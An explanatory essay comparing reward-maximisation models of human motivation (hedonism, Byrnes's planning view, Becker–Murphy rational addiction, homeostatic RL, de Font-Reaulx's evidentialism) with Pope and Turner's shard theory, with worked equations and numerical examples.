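# Reward maximisation or learned value shards: two models of human motivation and the evidence between them

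## What "reward" and "value" mean here, and where the dispute comes from

People learn from reward. When something they do turns out well, they become more likely to do it again. Psychologists and neuroscientists broadly agree on this, but they agree less about what kind of motivation this learning produces. In the reward-maximiser model, people choose whatever they expect to bring the most reward over time. In the shard model, past reward has left them with many separate attachments to particular foods, people and activities, and they act on those without aiming at reward as such.

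A woman goes for pizza with her friends after work. A defender of the reward-maximiser picture would say that she weighed the evening against alternatives, such as a run or an early night, and picked the one she expected to be most rewarding. A defender of the shard picture would say that earlier pizzas left her with a tendency to head for pizza when she is hungry and near the shop, that earlier evenings with her friends left her with a tendency to go where they go, and that tonight both tendencies led her to go for pizza.

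Both accounts predict the same evening, so watching her would not show which is right. They make different predictions when someone offers her the reward without the pizza and the friends, or the pizza and the friends without the reward. Anyone running that test must first specify which reward they mean, because the word covers at least four things.

### Four things called "reward"

In everyday speech the reward is the object, here the pizza. Scientists use the word this way too, though they have trouble saying what rewarding objects have in common. The neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz points out in *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals* (2015) that the body has no receptor for reward, whereas the eye has receptors for light. Researchers therefore identify rewards by behaviour, counting anything that makes an individual come back for more. Schultz's examples include beer, beauty, babies and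 social company. On this definition "people pursue rewards" is close to a tautology, and both models can accept it. The same is true of some claims that sound much stronger. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, Rolls defends a theory of motivation in which each reward specified by the genes is a goal for action. These goals are objects such as food, so the theory does not imply that anyone seeks a state of their own brain.

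The reward signal, by contrast, is the brain's signal that things have gone well, and it changes later behaviour. It occurs in the woman's brain when she bites into the slice, and she need not know it exists.

Experiments on animals suggest that the pleasure of eating is distinct from the signal, though the two usually occur together. Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge (2009), in *Dissecting components of reward*, measured pleasure by facial reactions, since both newborn babies and rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Suppressing dopamine, a chemical messenger central to reward learning, made animals pursue rewards less but did not reduce these signs of enjoyment. Stimulating opioid receptors in a spot of about a cubic millimetre in the rat's brain doubled or tripled them. Inferring a rat's feelings from its face is open to doubt, but if the inference holds even roughly,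 seeking dopamine activity would be different from seeking pleasure.

Finally, reward can be a number in a mathematical model. Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent can learn from feedback on its actions. Its models contain a reward function, which assigns a number, r, to what happens at each step. *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) gives the standard definition, in which an ideal agent maximises the expected discounted sum of these numbers, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where γ is between 0 and 1 and makes later reward count for less.

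It is unclear what reward is for the woman in the pizza shop, because nobody wrote a reward function for her as a programmer does for a game-playing program. De Font-Reaulx, a philosopher, calls this the puzzle of reward. Her reward has to be simple enough for an innate signal to supply, or it could not drive learning from infancy, but it also has to be what she is ultimately trying to get. If it is the innate signal that sugar and sex set off, then science and love are only means to that signal, and her best possible life would be spent pressing a button that triggers it directly, which researchers call wireheading. If it is instead the satisfaction of her own goals, such as proving a theorem or seeing her children flourish, then we still need to explain how she acquired those goals, which learning from reward was supposed to do.

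De Font-Reaulx tries to resolve the problem by separating the two roles. He proposes that reward signals are evidence about a quantity of basic value that the mind tries to estimate, much as signals from the retina are evidence about distance. The shard model separates the roles more drastically. In that model, people still learn from reward signals, but the things they want need not all serve a single target.

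### How a reward changes later behaviour

Reinforcement is the strengthening of behaviour by what follows it. In a classic experiment by the psychologist Edward Thorndike, a cat in a cage happens to press a lever, gets food, and then presses the lever more and more readily. Ivan Pavlov's dog learned without having to act. After a bell had often preceded food, the dog salivated at the bell.

Some stimuli, called primary reinforcers, trigger the reward signal without prior learning. The standard example is high-calorie food, at least for someone who is hungry. Other stimuli, such as a twenty-dollar bill or the sign over the pizza shop, become attractive because they predict something rewarding.

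What drives the learning, in most current models, is the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. De Font-Reaulx illustrates it with a mouse that hears a sound and then gets cheese. Write V(sound) for the reward that the mouse expects once it hears the sound, and V(next) for what it expects after the cheese. Leaving the discount γ aside, the error is

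δ = r + V(next) − V(sound)

and the mouse's new expectation is the old one plus δ. At first the sound means nothing, so V(sound) = 0. The cheese is worth r = 1 and nothing further follows it, so V(next) = 0. The error is 1, and V(sound) rises from 0 to 1. The next time cheese follows the sound, the error is 1 − 1 = 0 and the mouse learns nothing new. If the cheese then fails to appear, the error is −1 and the expectation drops back to 0. Modellers usually multiply the error by a learning rate so that a single surprise does not overturn everything. At a rate of 0.1 the expectation would climb to 0.1 after the first piece of cheese and 0.19 after the second.

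Dopamine neurons in the midbrain behave much like δ. *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond* recounts that in 1997 Schultz and colleagues showed that these neurons in macaque monkeys fired more at unexpected juice but not at expected juice. When a visual cue preceded the juice, the neurons fired at the cue instead, and when the juice failed to arrive, they fired less than usual. According to *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, when a reward comes late, firing dips at the usual time and a burst follows when the reward arrives. Schultz (2013), in *Updating dopamine reward signals*, reports that 75–80 per cent of midbrain dopamine neurons respond in this rather uniform way to unpredicted food or liquid.

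So the best-known "reward signal" in the brain tracks δ, the surprise, rather than r, the reward itself. This matters for the dispute about motivation because an agent that maximised the sum of r would be content with excellent pizza every Friday for life, while an agent that wanted bursts of dopamine firing would find the same Fridays nearly worthless once it had come to expect them. Anyone who says that people maximise "their dopamine" has to specify which of these they mean. In most versions of the reward-maximiser picture, people maximise r.

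After a prediction error, credit assignment determines which of the preceding thoughts and movements the reward strengthens. Before her first bite, the woman had thought, among other things, that it would be fun to see the others, that the shop was round the corner, and that it was time to get her wallet out. Much of Turner's argument, which uses a similar evening as an example, depends on this process. Reward strengthens the thoughts she was having at the time, which were mostly about pizza and friends. If she had gone in thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, the same process would have strengthened the habit of choosing things for their reward. The learning rule can therefore produce either a reward-seeker or a friend-seeker, and which it produces in people is an empirical question.

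So far, the woman could simply be learning which actions led to reward. This is model-free learning, and it adjusts slowly to new information. Suppose a colleague tells her that the good cook has left. A model-free learner would keep going back until enough bad pizzas had lowered her expectation. A person with a world model, a learned picture of how things are and what actions would lead to, can infer that the pizza will be worse and stay away without tasting it. Learning that predicts outcomes and evaluates them at the moment of choice is called model-based.

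Both kinds of learning involve prediction errors. Schultz describes a task in which experimenters repeatedly switched which of two options gave a reward, until the monkeys learned that the options swap. One trial after a new switch, the monkeys' dopamine responses had already reversed, although the monkeys had not yet received a reward from the newly rewarded option. The reversal could only have come from inference. Something similar presumably happens in de Font-Reaulx's example of a man who wants a donut, reads "600 calories" on the label, and wants it less.

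Model-based choice needs some way of evaluating the outcomes it predicts, and the two accounts disagree about how this happens. When the woman imagines the evening ahead, she may be scoring it by the reward she expects, or she may be responding to the pizza and friends in the imagined scene.

### Where the contrast comes from

Philosophers debated a closely related question long before neuroscience existed. Psychological hedonism is the doctrine that people ultimately desire only their own pleasure and the absence of pain. Jeremy Bentham is its most famous defender. Before him, in the 1720s, Joseph Butler objected that eating pleases only someone who already wants food, so the desire for pleasure cannot be the only desire.

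The current wording of the contrast comes from people who work on AI safety. *Shard Theory* (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022), a series of essays on the web forum LessWrong, examines how a learning system acquires its values, with humans as the obvious case to study. In the central essay, *The shard theory of human values*, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner call humans "value shard-executors" rather than reward maximisers. The phrase echoes a saying from evolutionary psychology, that organisms execute adaptations and do not maximise fitness. Evolution explains why sugar is rewarding, but hardly anyone eats dessert in order to have more descendants. Pope and Turner make the corresponding claim about reward, which on their account explains why the woman likes seeing her friends but is not her goal in seeing them.

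A shard is one of these learned influences on choice, active mainly in situations like those where it was reinforced. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a short notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was a postdoctoral researcher, gives the example of a "friendship-shard". This shard develops from moments when a friend smiled, and it influences a person to spend time with the friend when the friend is near.

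*Two notions of a goal*, an essay written partly in reply to Turner, agrees that agents typically do not learn to pursue reward as such, but denies that reward only shapes behaviour. It separates target states, which an agent pursues, from success metrics, by which the agent registers how good a state is. Eating an ice cream is a target state, and the value that the reward signal conveys is the success metric. The essay argues that people keep learning all their lives, so they must constantly choose between a known good (the usual pizza shop) and the chance of finding something better (the new one across the road). How they balance the two is hard to explain, it argues, unless they are in some sense optimising for reward. It also appeals to the common-currency hypothesis, which holds that the brain compares unlike options on a single scale of value.

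The argument about exploration seems the better of the two. A shard theorist can accept that the brain compares pizza with a run on one scale and still deny that the scale measures expected reward. It is less clear how shard theory would explain why someone crosses the road to try a shop that has never rewarded her. One possible explanation is curiosity reinforced by past discoveries, but a shard theorist would have to show that it produces the trade-offs people make.

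In reinforcement learning, "value" means expected future reward, the V in the mouse's equation. In ordinary speech, a person's values are what she would stand by on reflection, such as honesty or her family. Pope and Turner use the word in a third sense, for any influence on a decision that a context activates, so a pull towards donuts counts. A woman who feels drawn in as she passes a bakery has a donut value in this sense, even if she wishes she did not and has forgotten about donuts by the time she reaches her desk.

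If their account is right, the same process attached her to her friends and to donuts, and a theory of that process needs a word for everything it produces, including what she disowns. That is the reason for using "value" so broadly, even though it sounds perverse. Her disapproval of the donut then needs its own explanation, perhaps that she also values her health and the two values conflict.

A definition this wide can explain too much. If she eats the donut, we can say she had a donut value, and if she walks on, we can say some other value was stronger. The reward-maximiser picture has the same problem, since we can always say that whatever she did must have promised the most reward. Each picture is testable only if its defenders commit to specifics before she reaches the bakery. A shard theorist has to tie each value to a history of reinforcement and to situations like those in which it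 was reinforced, and a defender of reward maximisation has to say what the reward is and how much of it she expects.

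## The reward-maximiser picture and its versions

Defenders of the reward-maximiser picture share a formula, but they disagree about what the reward is and about whether people calculate it, estimate it, or only behave as if they did.

### The formula

In reinforcement learning an agent is in some situation, takes an action, receives a reward and ends up in a new situation. Its policy, written π, is a complete rule for what to do in every situation it might meet. An ideal agent picks the policy that makes this quantity as large as possible:

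E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

The agent gets rewards r₁, r₂ and so on at successive steps while it follows π. The discount factor γ shrinks later rewards, as before. E stands for expected value, the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability.

Suppose pizza tonight is worth 14 to the woman if the good cook is in and 6 if he isn't. The odds are even, so its expected value is 10. It also has a value of −4 tomorrow, when she will be tired. A run is worth 3 tonight and 5 tomorrow. If γ is 0.9, the pizza totals 10 − 3.6 = 6.4 and the run totals 3 + 4.5 = 7.5, so she should run. If γ is 0.5, the pizza totals 8 and the run 5.5, so she should have the pizza. A defender who may choose γ after seeing what she does can explain either choice.

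Many researchers in the field accept the reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of some such number. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that some goals do not fit this description. One of their examples can be adapted to the woman's week. Suppose she would be equally content to stay home on both Thursday and Friday, go out only on Thursday, or go out only on Friday, but wants to avoid going out twice. Suppose also that her reward depends only on which evening it is and what she does. If she stays home on Thursday, she is equally content to go out or stay in on Friday, so both Friday choices must carry the same reward. The same reasoning applies to Thursday. Going out twice must then bring the same total reward as each of the other three options, and no choice of rewards can make it worse.

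The difficulty disappears if Friday's situation includes a memory of Thursday, because going out on Friday can then carry a penalty if she also went out on Thursday. This flexibility lets the formula describe more behaviour, but it adds to the worry that the formula can be made to fit almost anything she does.

### Wanting the signal itself

For psychological hedonists such as Bentham, r is pleasure. In a more modern variant, r is the brain's innate reward signal. De Font-Reaulx calls the view that reward consists of such innate signals nativism and finds it implicit in much neuroscience.

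The best argument for this version is that it leaves little unexplained. A newborn has no ambitions, but milk sets off a reward signal from the start. Everything she later wants could have become attractive by predicting that signal, first the bottle, then money, then the sign over the pizza shop. Reward both trains her and motivates her. Hedonists can add that the desire for pleasure seems to need no further motive. As an adult, she works for money and wants the money for evenings out, but it would be odd to ask her why she wants to enjoy herself.

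The weak step is the inference from what trained her to what she wants. The signal may explain why she wants pizza without being what she wants, which is close to the gap Butler pointed to. There is also a second problem if Berridge and colleagues are right that dopamine and pleasure can vary independently in rats. Someone who seeks pleasure would then sometimes choose differently from someone who seeks dopamine activity, so a defender has to pick one as the goal.

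### Scoring imagined plans

In the planning version, the woman need not want any signal or think about reward at all. Steven Byrnes describes a mechanism for this in *Reward Function Design* (2025), part of his work on the safety of future AI systems that learn the way brains do. He separates two components of the brain's learning system. An innate reward function responds to events such as pain, or eating when hungry. When someone considers a complicated plan, a learned value function estimates how much reward it will lead to. If she carries out the plan, the reward she gets corrects the estimate for next time.

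The estimate and the reward can therefore disagree, especially about things she has never tried. Byrnes gives the example of a highly addictive drug, which many people avoid because they don't want to become addicted. Their reward function would respond strongly if they took it, but they are choosing a plan, and their value function gives the plan of taking it a low score. Some people even change their reward function to match their value function. For example, an alcoholic may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant.

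This is still more or less reward maximisation in familiar situations, because learning keeps pushing the value function towards an accurate estimate of future reward. In unfamiliar situations, the person maximises an estimate that may be badly wrong. Byrnes does not claim that people want reward. He thinks that whether a learning system ends up caring about its reward function depends on how it works in detail.

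The planning version is attractive because it needs little beyond mechanisms that have independent support, such as prediction errors and the ability to infer what an action would lead to. An obvious objection is that people also act well when no reward will ever arrive. Byrnes imagines an all-powerful being who offers him a button. Pressing it would vaporise a planet of billions of happy aliens, too far away ever to affect him, and get his spouse a small bubble tea. He would refuse, even though nobody would ever know.

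Byrnes proposes that thoughts can trigger reward signals too. He uses the simpler example of a big spider. Genes can build a detector for a spider in view, but not for one that a person only has reason to think is nearby. If a spider counted as bad only when seen, she could feel better by closing her eyes, and she would soon learn that unseen spiders are harmless. Byrnes suggests that the brain also learns to recognise the thought of a spider and responds with a real negative reward. In the same way, the thought of the suffering aliens would be immediately unpleasant, much like stubbing a toe.

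This is a conjecture about brain circuits, and Byrnes supports it mainly by arguing that a brain without such a mechanism would learn the wrong things. It shows that reward maximisation need not predict selfishness. But it also makes the view harder to test, because a defender can explain any act of kindness by saying that the person wanted to avoid an unpleasant thought or have a pleasant one.

A bolder claim, common in the same online debate, is that people do aim at reward but are bad at it. One argument for it is that reinforcement can produce behaviour that follows reward when its source changes. A learner that has only ever earned reward from the left of two levers acquires a habit of pressing left, and keeps doing so for a long time after the experimenter swaps the levers. But if a learner can remember its recent rewards and is trained through hundreds of swaps, it earns the most reward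 by staying with a lever while it gives reward and switching after a few failures, so reinforcement tends to build that strategy. The learner then follows the reward from lever to lever, although the training rule only strengthened what had worked. Schultz's monkeys, whose dopamine responses reversed one trial after a swap, may have learned something similar.

The argument works against the claim that reinforcement can never produce a reward-seeker. It is less convincing as a claim about people in general, because the result depends on the learner's history. If the woman's friends have been good company for twenty years, she has never been trained to drop them when the reward comes from elsewhere.

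### Stable tastes and rational addiction

Economists have a version that makes no claims about the brain. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) propose treating tastes as stable over time and the same for everyone, like the Rocky Mountains. When two people behave differently, or one person changes, the economist should look for a difference in prices or incomes. Prices here include hidden ones, such as the time and skill it takes to enjoy something. Stigler and Becker admit that they cannot prove this assumption directly, but they defend it as the more useful one, because an economist who attributes a change in behaviour to a change in tastes may stop looking before finding another explanation.

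Their main example is a man who wants more good music the more of it he hears. They argue that he always wanted the same thing, musical appreciation, whereas the usual view is that he has acquired a taste. He produces this appreciation from his time and his trained ear. As his ear improves, he needs less listening time to produce the same amount of appreciation, so he chooses to produce more.

Heroin works the other way round. The user wants euphoria, but the more he has had in the past, the more heroin he needs to get it again. Say a dose once gave him 10 units of euphoria and now gives 5. Since each unit now takes twice as much heroin, he settles for 8 units, but he needs 1.6 doses to get them. He now uses more heroin and gets less euphoria, even though his tastes haven't changed.

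Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, turned this idea into a full model. A person plans their consumption over the rest of their life, of length T, to maximise

∫₀ᵀ e^(−ρt) u(y, c, S) dt

At each moment t, c is the amount of the addictive good consumed and y is everything else. The function u gives the utility of that moment. The term e^(−ρt) does the work of γ, and a larger ρ means a more impatient person. What makes the model one of addiction is S, the stock of past consumption. In the simplest case it changes at the rate

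dS/dt = c − kS

where k is the rate at which the effects of past use fade. If someone smokes 20 cigarettes a day and a tenth of the stock fades daily, the stock settles at 200, where fading exactly offsets new smoking.

For a harmful good, a bigger stock lowers utility. It can also raise the benefit of one more cigarette, so that the smoker feels worse overall and gains more from lighting up. Becker and Murphy call someone potentially addicted if consuming more now leads them to consume more later. With utility and earnings that are quadratic functions, this happens when

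(ρ + 2k) × a > b

where a measures how strongly the stock raises the benefit of another unit, and b measures how quickly the harm from each further addition to the stock grows. Take k = 0.1, a = 2 and b = 0.45. For a person with ρ = 0.05, the left side is 0.5 and the condition holds. For a more patient person with ρ = 0.01 it is 0.42, and the condition fails. Impatient people are thus more prone to harmful addictions, and the same good can be addictive for one person and not for another.

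When past use increases the desire to use now strongly enough, the model has a tipping point in the stock of past consumption. Someone slightly above it consumes more and more, while someone slightly below it consumes less and less until they stop. Becker and Murphy use this to explain why few people take a little cocaine regularly, and why a short period of stress can leave a person with a lasting habit. They also use the model to explain quitting "cold turkey". With a strong addiction, smoking today makes sense mainly if one will also smoke tomorrow, so a person who plans to stop loses most of the reason to smoke today.

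The same link between present and future use yields the model's most distinctive prediction. If smokers learn that cigarettes will be dearer next year, they should smoke less now, before the price has changed, because smoking now would increase an appetite that will be expensive to satisfy. Someone acting on habit alone would wait for the price to rise. (Cigarette consumption does fall when legislatures announce future tax increases, according to *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, though the same paper calls earlier evidence for the model very fragile.)

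Critics complained that the approach portrays addicts as happy. Becker and Murphy reply that people often become addicted because something has made them miserable, and that they would be more miserable without the drug. Their reply is less persuasive about addicts who want to stop and can't. They compare these addicts to single people who say they want to marry but can't. In both cases, they argue, the person will act once they find a way to make the long-term benefits sufficiently outweigh the short-term difficulties. They see a smoker who joins one clinic after another as searching for an easier way to quit.

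A shard theorist could accept most of this model, including the stock, because reinforcement should also make past use strengthen a present pull. They would dispute the single consistent plan. Becker and Murphy contrast their model with accounts in which different preferences or personalities fight for control of a person's behaviour, which are much closer to shard theory. The assumption of stable tastes does little to settle this dispute, because an economist can describe nearly any change in what someone wants as a change in some unobserved stock. The response to future prices is better evidence because it requires foresight, but people with many separate attachments can also look ahead.

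### Reward that depends on bodily need

So far, defenders have been free to choose what r stands for. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, object that theories of learning are circular, with animals seeking reward and reward defined as whatever animals seek. They avoid this circularity by defining reward in terms of the state of the body, which can be measured.

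The body keeps variables such as glucose and temperature near a setpoint. Keramati and Gutkin define drive, D, as the distance from the setpoint, bent so that large deviations count disproportionately. The reward from an outcome is the reduction in drive that it brings:

r = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose the setpoint for some nutrient is 10, drive is the squared distance from it, reward is the reduction in drive, and a meal adds 3. For someone very hungry, at 4, the meal reduces drive from 36 to 9, a reward of 27. For someone at 7, it reduces drive from 9 to 0, a reward of 9. For someone already at 10, the meal overshoots and raises drive from 0 to 9, a reward of −9. So the same meal can be wonderful, pleasant or sickening, depending on how hungry the person is.

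Keramati and Gutkin then prove that an animal that maximises its discounted sum of these rewards also minimises its discounted deviation from the setpoint. The proof requires γ to be below 1. Without discounting, the rewards along any route add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, because the intermediate values cancel. An animal that goes from a drive of 36 to 9 and then to 0 collects 27 + 9 = 36. One that first starves itself until its drive is 64 and then eats until its drive is 0 collects −28 + 64 = 36. With γ at 0.9 the totals are 35.1 and 29.6, so the animal has a reason to eat now. For the same reason, a well-fed animal gains nothing by going hungry to enjoy its next meal more.

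This is probably the clearest case in which "maximises reward" has definite content, but it has trouble explaining some of the evidence. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin model, thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water in the mouth but not for the same water delivered directly to the stomach, though both relieve thirst. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that the brain estimates the reduction in drive from taste and other sensations in the mouth. This estimate can be wrong, and they suggest that animals seek saccharin, which has no calories, because its sweetness leads the brain to overestimate the reduction in drive. To account for people who go on eating very palatable food when full, they have to add a bonus to the reward that is unrelated to need. The theory also has no obvious setpoint for seeing friends, as it does for glucose and temperature.

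### Reward as evidence

Saccharin raises the question, central to de Font-Reaulx's account, of what a reward signal represents. If the signal can be wrong, it must represent something other than itself.

Nativism treats love and science as mere means to a reward signal that wireheading would supply more easily. De Font-Reaulx argues that this clashes with what people think of their own behaviour. They regard compulsive scrolling through bad news as something gone wrong, and on reflection they can resist it, but resisting would be a mistake if the signal were their goal.

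The alternative view, that reward is the achievement of a person's own goals, avoids this problem but leads to a regress. Learning a goal requires some standard of success. If an earlier goal supplied that standard, we can ask how the person learned the earlier goal, and so on back to infancy.

De Font-Reaulx calls his own view evidentialism, because it treats reward signals only as evidence about basic value. His agent still maximises an expected discounted sum, but a sum of basic value, which it cannot observe directly. It starts with beliefs about what has basic value and revises them by Bayes' rule as signals come in. Suppose the woman thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a new dish is good. If good dishes set off the reward signal nine times in ten and bad ones one time in ten, one signal should raise her confidence to 90 per cent. Now suppose someone offers her an electrode that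 sets off the signal every time she presses a button. She knows that it would do so whether or not anything good was happening, so the signal doesn't change her estimate of basic value and gives her no reason to press the button.

This depends on her knowing how the electrode works. De Font-Reaulx shows that simple prediction-error learning, with no Bayesian reasoning, can also reach correct estimates, but only if the signals are right on average. In his example of failure, healthy eating has basic value for an agent but sugar triggers the signal, so the agent never learns the truth. A person may well have both kinds of learning. She could then know that the electrode was misleading her and still feel a growing pull towards it, much as an optical illusion persists after someone measures the lines.

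The online discussion *reward is the evidence from which we learn about our values* raises a harder case. A sadist feels good whenever he hurts someone, but he doesn't endorse hurting people and avoids it. An evidentialist would like to say that the sadist has dismissed the pleasure as misleading evidence, but the sadist needs some grounds for dismissing it. If everything he knows about basic value came from reward signals, it is unclear why he should trust the ones that favour kindness over the ones that favour cruelty. De Font-Reaulx's formal model assumes that the agent already knows how signals relate to value, which is what the sadist would need to know.

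In an online comment on Byrnes's essay, under the name paul dfr, he adds that the view gives an agent a reason to hesitate before doing anything irreversible, since its signals might be wrong about what matters. Byrnes was not persuaded that the distinction describes people. He replied that a reward function is whatever fills that slot in the learning algorithm, and that neither reward as the goal nor reward as evidence of the goal fits well with how people feel about their innate drives.

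De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role, as the quantity that regulates motivation in proportion to its size, and says that nothing in the world need correspond to it. He imagines a man called Kurt who optimises for holiness. We could explain everything Kurt does without believing that anything is holy. This definition lets de Font-Reaulx avoid committing to objective values, but it brings back the worry about triviality, because if basic value is whatever moves people, they pursue it by definition.

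On this view, there is only one such quantity and it never changes, which keeps the view from being trivial. When the woman comes to care about a new friend, she has revised an estimate, but her ultimate target is the same as when she was a baby. De Font-Reaulx accepts that she therefore wants nothing purely for its own sake, including her friends and her work, because every motivation tracks expected basic value. So he still sides with the maximisers against Turner, even though his agent refuses the electrode.

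## The shard picture: how reinforcement is said to build values

Shard theorists think people lack the single lifelong goal that de Font-Reaulx's agent has. Pope and Turner use the example of a baby and a pouch of juice to explain how reward could build many separate values instead. Their explanation depends on three assumptions about the brain.

### Assumptions about the brain

Pope and Turner assume that the brain learns most of its circuits from scratch. This applies mainly to the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, where they assume the connections between neighbouring cells start out close to random. Genes still supply reflexes, basic bodily functions and the circuits that produce the reward signal.

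They argue for this from the limits on what genes can build. Even if fearing death would be useful, genes couldn't directly connect the concept of death to the brain's fear circuits. Children have to learn what death is, and the cells that end up storing the concept differ from child to child, so genes can't specify in advance which cells to connect. Genes can make sugar rewarding directly because taste reaches the brain along much the same nerves in everyone. A fear of death would have to arise by some indirect route, such as the one Byrnes proposes for the thought of a spider.

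They also assume that the brain constantly predicts what it will sense and corrects itself when it is wrong. *Shard Theory: An Overview* (2022), by their collaborator David Udell, gives the example of a person who guesses what is at the edge of her vision, then looks and finds out. Researchers call this self-supervised learning because the next sensation supplies the right answer, so no teacher is needed. Rewards are too rare to teach a baby how the world works, so his world model has to come largely from prediction.

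Finally, they assume that the brain does reinforcement learning, with a built-in and fairly crude process for credit assignment. One rule that Udell considers plausible is to strengthen everything the brain computed in the last thirty seconds, except what it was already computing before that. This rule would make many mistakes. If the baby kicked his left leg just before the juice arrived, it would strengthen the kick. But kicks precede juice only by chance, and the next one might precede a bump on the shin, whereas reaching for the pouch precedes juice again and again. Over many rewards, the reaching gets stronger and the kicking mostly doesn't.

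### The baby and the juice pouch

Pope and colleagues describe a baby who starts with reflexes, such as sucking, and a lot of undirected movement. By luck, some juice gets onto his tongue. The sugar triggers the reward signal, and credit assignment strengthens whatever he was doing with his eyes and hands. After a few such accidents, he has a rule of thumb, or heuristic: when the juice pouch is in front of him, he grabs it.

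This heuristic is useless when the pouch is behind him. But if he happens to turn round and see the pouch, he grabs it, and the reward strengthens the turning as well as the grabbing. Crying can be reinforced in the same way, if it brings an adult who holds the pouch where he can see it. Each new behaviour works by producing the situation that triggers an older one.

Meanwhile the baby's world model improves and comes to include juice as something that exists when he isn't looking at it. His heuristics can now attach to that concept. He used to grab when a coloured patch appeared in the middle of his view, but now he can start crawling because he believes there is juice in the kitchen. This is why shard theorists expect most values to concern things in the world rather than sensations.

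Later he learns to plan. He imagines crawling to the kitchen and finding the pouch, so he crawls there. If he gets his juice, credit assignment strengthens the planning too. Pope and Turner call the collection of juice-related influences, from the grab to the plan, a juice shard.

A person's shards can favour different plans, and shard theorists describe this as bidding. A bid is just an influence on the planning process. A juice shard, for example, influences planning in ways that made plans involving juice more likely to go ahead in the past. It might do so by bringing a memory of juice to mind at the right moment.

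Suppose the juice shard adds 3 to the score of any plan in which the baby expects to get juice, and a second shard, built by smiles and cuddles, adds 2 to any plan in which he ends up near his aunt. Crawling to the kitchen scores 3, staying with his aunt scores 2, and crawling to an aunt who is holding the juice scores 5. If the aunt and the juice are in opposite corners, and each shard's contribution depends on what he is looking at, he may set off for one, catch sight of the other and turn back. These numbers are only an illustration, because Pope and Turner don't say how the contributions combine or how to measure them.

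Now suppose that, many years later, someone offers him an electrode that triggers his reward signal whenever he presses a switch. The juice shard responds to juice in the imagined future, and this future has none, so the shard adds no support for the plan. Neither does the aunt shard. If he also foresees that he would spend his days at the switch and lose interest in everything else, both shards weigh against the plan, and the size of the reward signal doesn't change that. He might have another shard that favours the switch, if he has often chosen things for how good they would feel, but shard theorists expect it to be one among many.

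This resembles the planning version of reward maximisation, except that a shard's bid isn't an estimate of future reward, so learning can't correct it for being inaccurate. Further reinforcement can still strengthen or weaken it. Udell allows that if shards could bargain perfectly, the person would act roughly like a maximiser of a single quantity. That quantity would be a blend of the things the shards value, such as juice and aunts, and need not include reward itself.

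### One update in numbers

Turner set out the general argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), shortly before the essay about the baby. The argument concerns policy-gradient methods, a family of learning rules that includes REINFORCE and PPO. These methods adjust a policy directly, making actions that brought reward more likely in similar situations.

Take two situations. In one, a juice pouch is in front of the baby. In the other, he is in a room with a button that triggers his reward signal directly. Either way, he reaches out or he doesn't. Let his tendency to reach in a given situation be a number θ, which sets the probability of reaching at

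p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

Both θs start at 0, so in either situation he would reach half the time. When he reaches and gets a reward r, REINFORCE changes the θ for that situation to

θ + α × r × (1 − p)

where α is the learning rate. The factor 1 − p is the slope of log p, and it shrinks as reaching becomes more certain. If he doesn't reach, he gets no reward and θ stays where it was.

If α is 1 and the juice is worth 1, his first juice raises the θ for the pouch from 0 to 0.5, and he will then reach for it 62 per cent of the time. A second juice raises θ to about 0.88 and the probability to 71 per cent, and a third raises the probability to 76 per cent. The θ for the button is still 0, even though pressing it would have been worth 10, because he has never been in that room.

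Reward appears in the rule that changes θ but not in the formula for p. When the baby next sees the pouch, he reaches for it because of his θ, without consulting any record of how rewarding the juice was. In a real brain the two situations would share many features, so a tendency to reach for pouches would spread to cartons and perhaps to buttons.

By the same arithmetic, he has an even chance of pressing the button if he is in the room with it. One press takes θ from 0 to 5, after which he presses it more than 99 per cent of the time. An adult can stay out of the room, but only because she can predict what would happen there, and this rule involves no prediction. Turner accepts this point and recommends keeping cocaine away from young children until they can understand addiction.

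Turner originally said that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. He withdrew that wording in November 2022 because it isn't true in general. For example, suppose the juice is sour and r is −1. The θ for the pouch falls from 0 to −0.5, and the baby now holds back 62 per cent of the time. The update has strengthened holding back, even though the baby didn't hold back before the reward.

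### Whether reward becomes the goal

Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without the thing that usually brings it over that thing without reward. The woman in the pizza shop would qualify if she preferred the reward signal without pizza to pizza without the reward signal. Turner thinks reinforcement is unlikely to give her that preference, because she was mostly thinking about pizza and friends when it happened.

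An obvious objection is that some of her thoughts probably were about reward. Turner answers with an AI agent that earns reward for putting away trash in a blue room. In principle, it could learn to put trash away because this leads to blue walls. Nobody expects that, and he asks why the agent should be more likely to learn to act on the thought "this will lead to reward". The comparison works well for the reward signal, which most people never think about, but less well for pleasure, which people notice, talk about and look forward to.

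Another reply is that training selects for whatever gets the most reward, so it should favour learners that aim at reward. Turner answers that evolution selected for leaving descendants but didn't produce people who aim to do so, and that aiming at anything that always accompanies reward gives a learner the same advantage. If reward comes only from reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours goal-seekers and red-seekers as much as reward-seekers.

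This argument gets weaker as life gets more varied. Suppose the baby enjoys ten different things, a hundred times each. The thought of juice is reinforced a hundred times, as is the thought of his aunt, but a thought like "this will be nice" could precede all ten and be reinforced a thousand times. Turner concedes that varied training might strengthen reward-seeking, though he says it equally favours agents who simply do the rewarded activities.

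Textbooks also contain theorems showing that certain learning methods eventually find the policy that gets the most reward. In value iteration, the learner assigns a value to every situation and repeatedly updates it from the situations that can follow, so that value spreads backwards from large rewards. With γ at 0.9, cocaine with a reward of 1,000 that is ten steps away adds about 349 to the value of the learner's current situation, far more than a nearby pizza with a reward of 10, so the learner would go a long way to get the cocaine. Turner says that the theorems don't apply to people, because a person who explored thoroughly enough to satisfy them would soon die.

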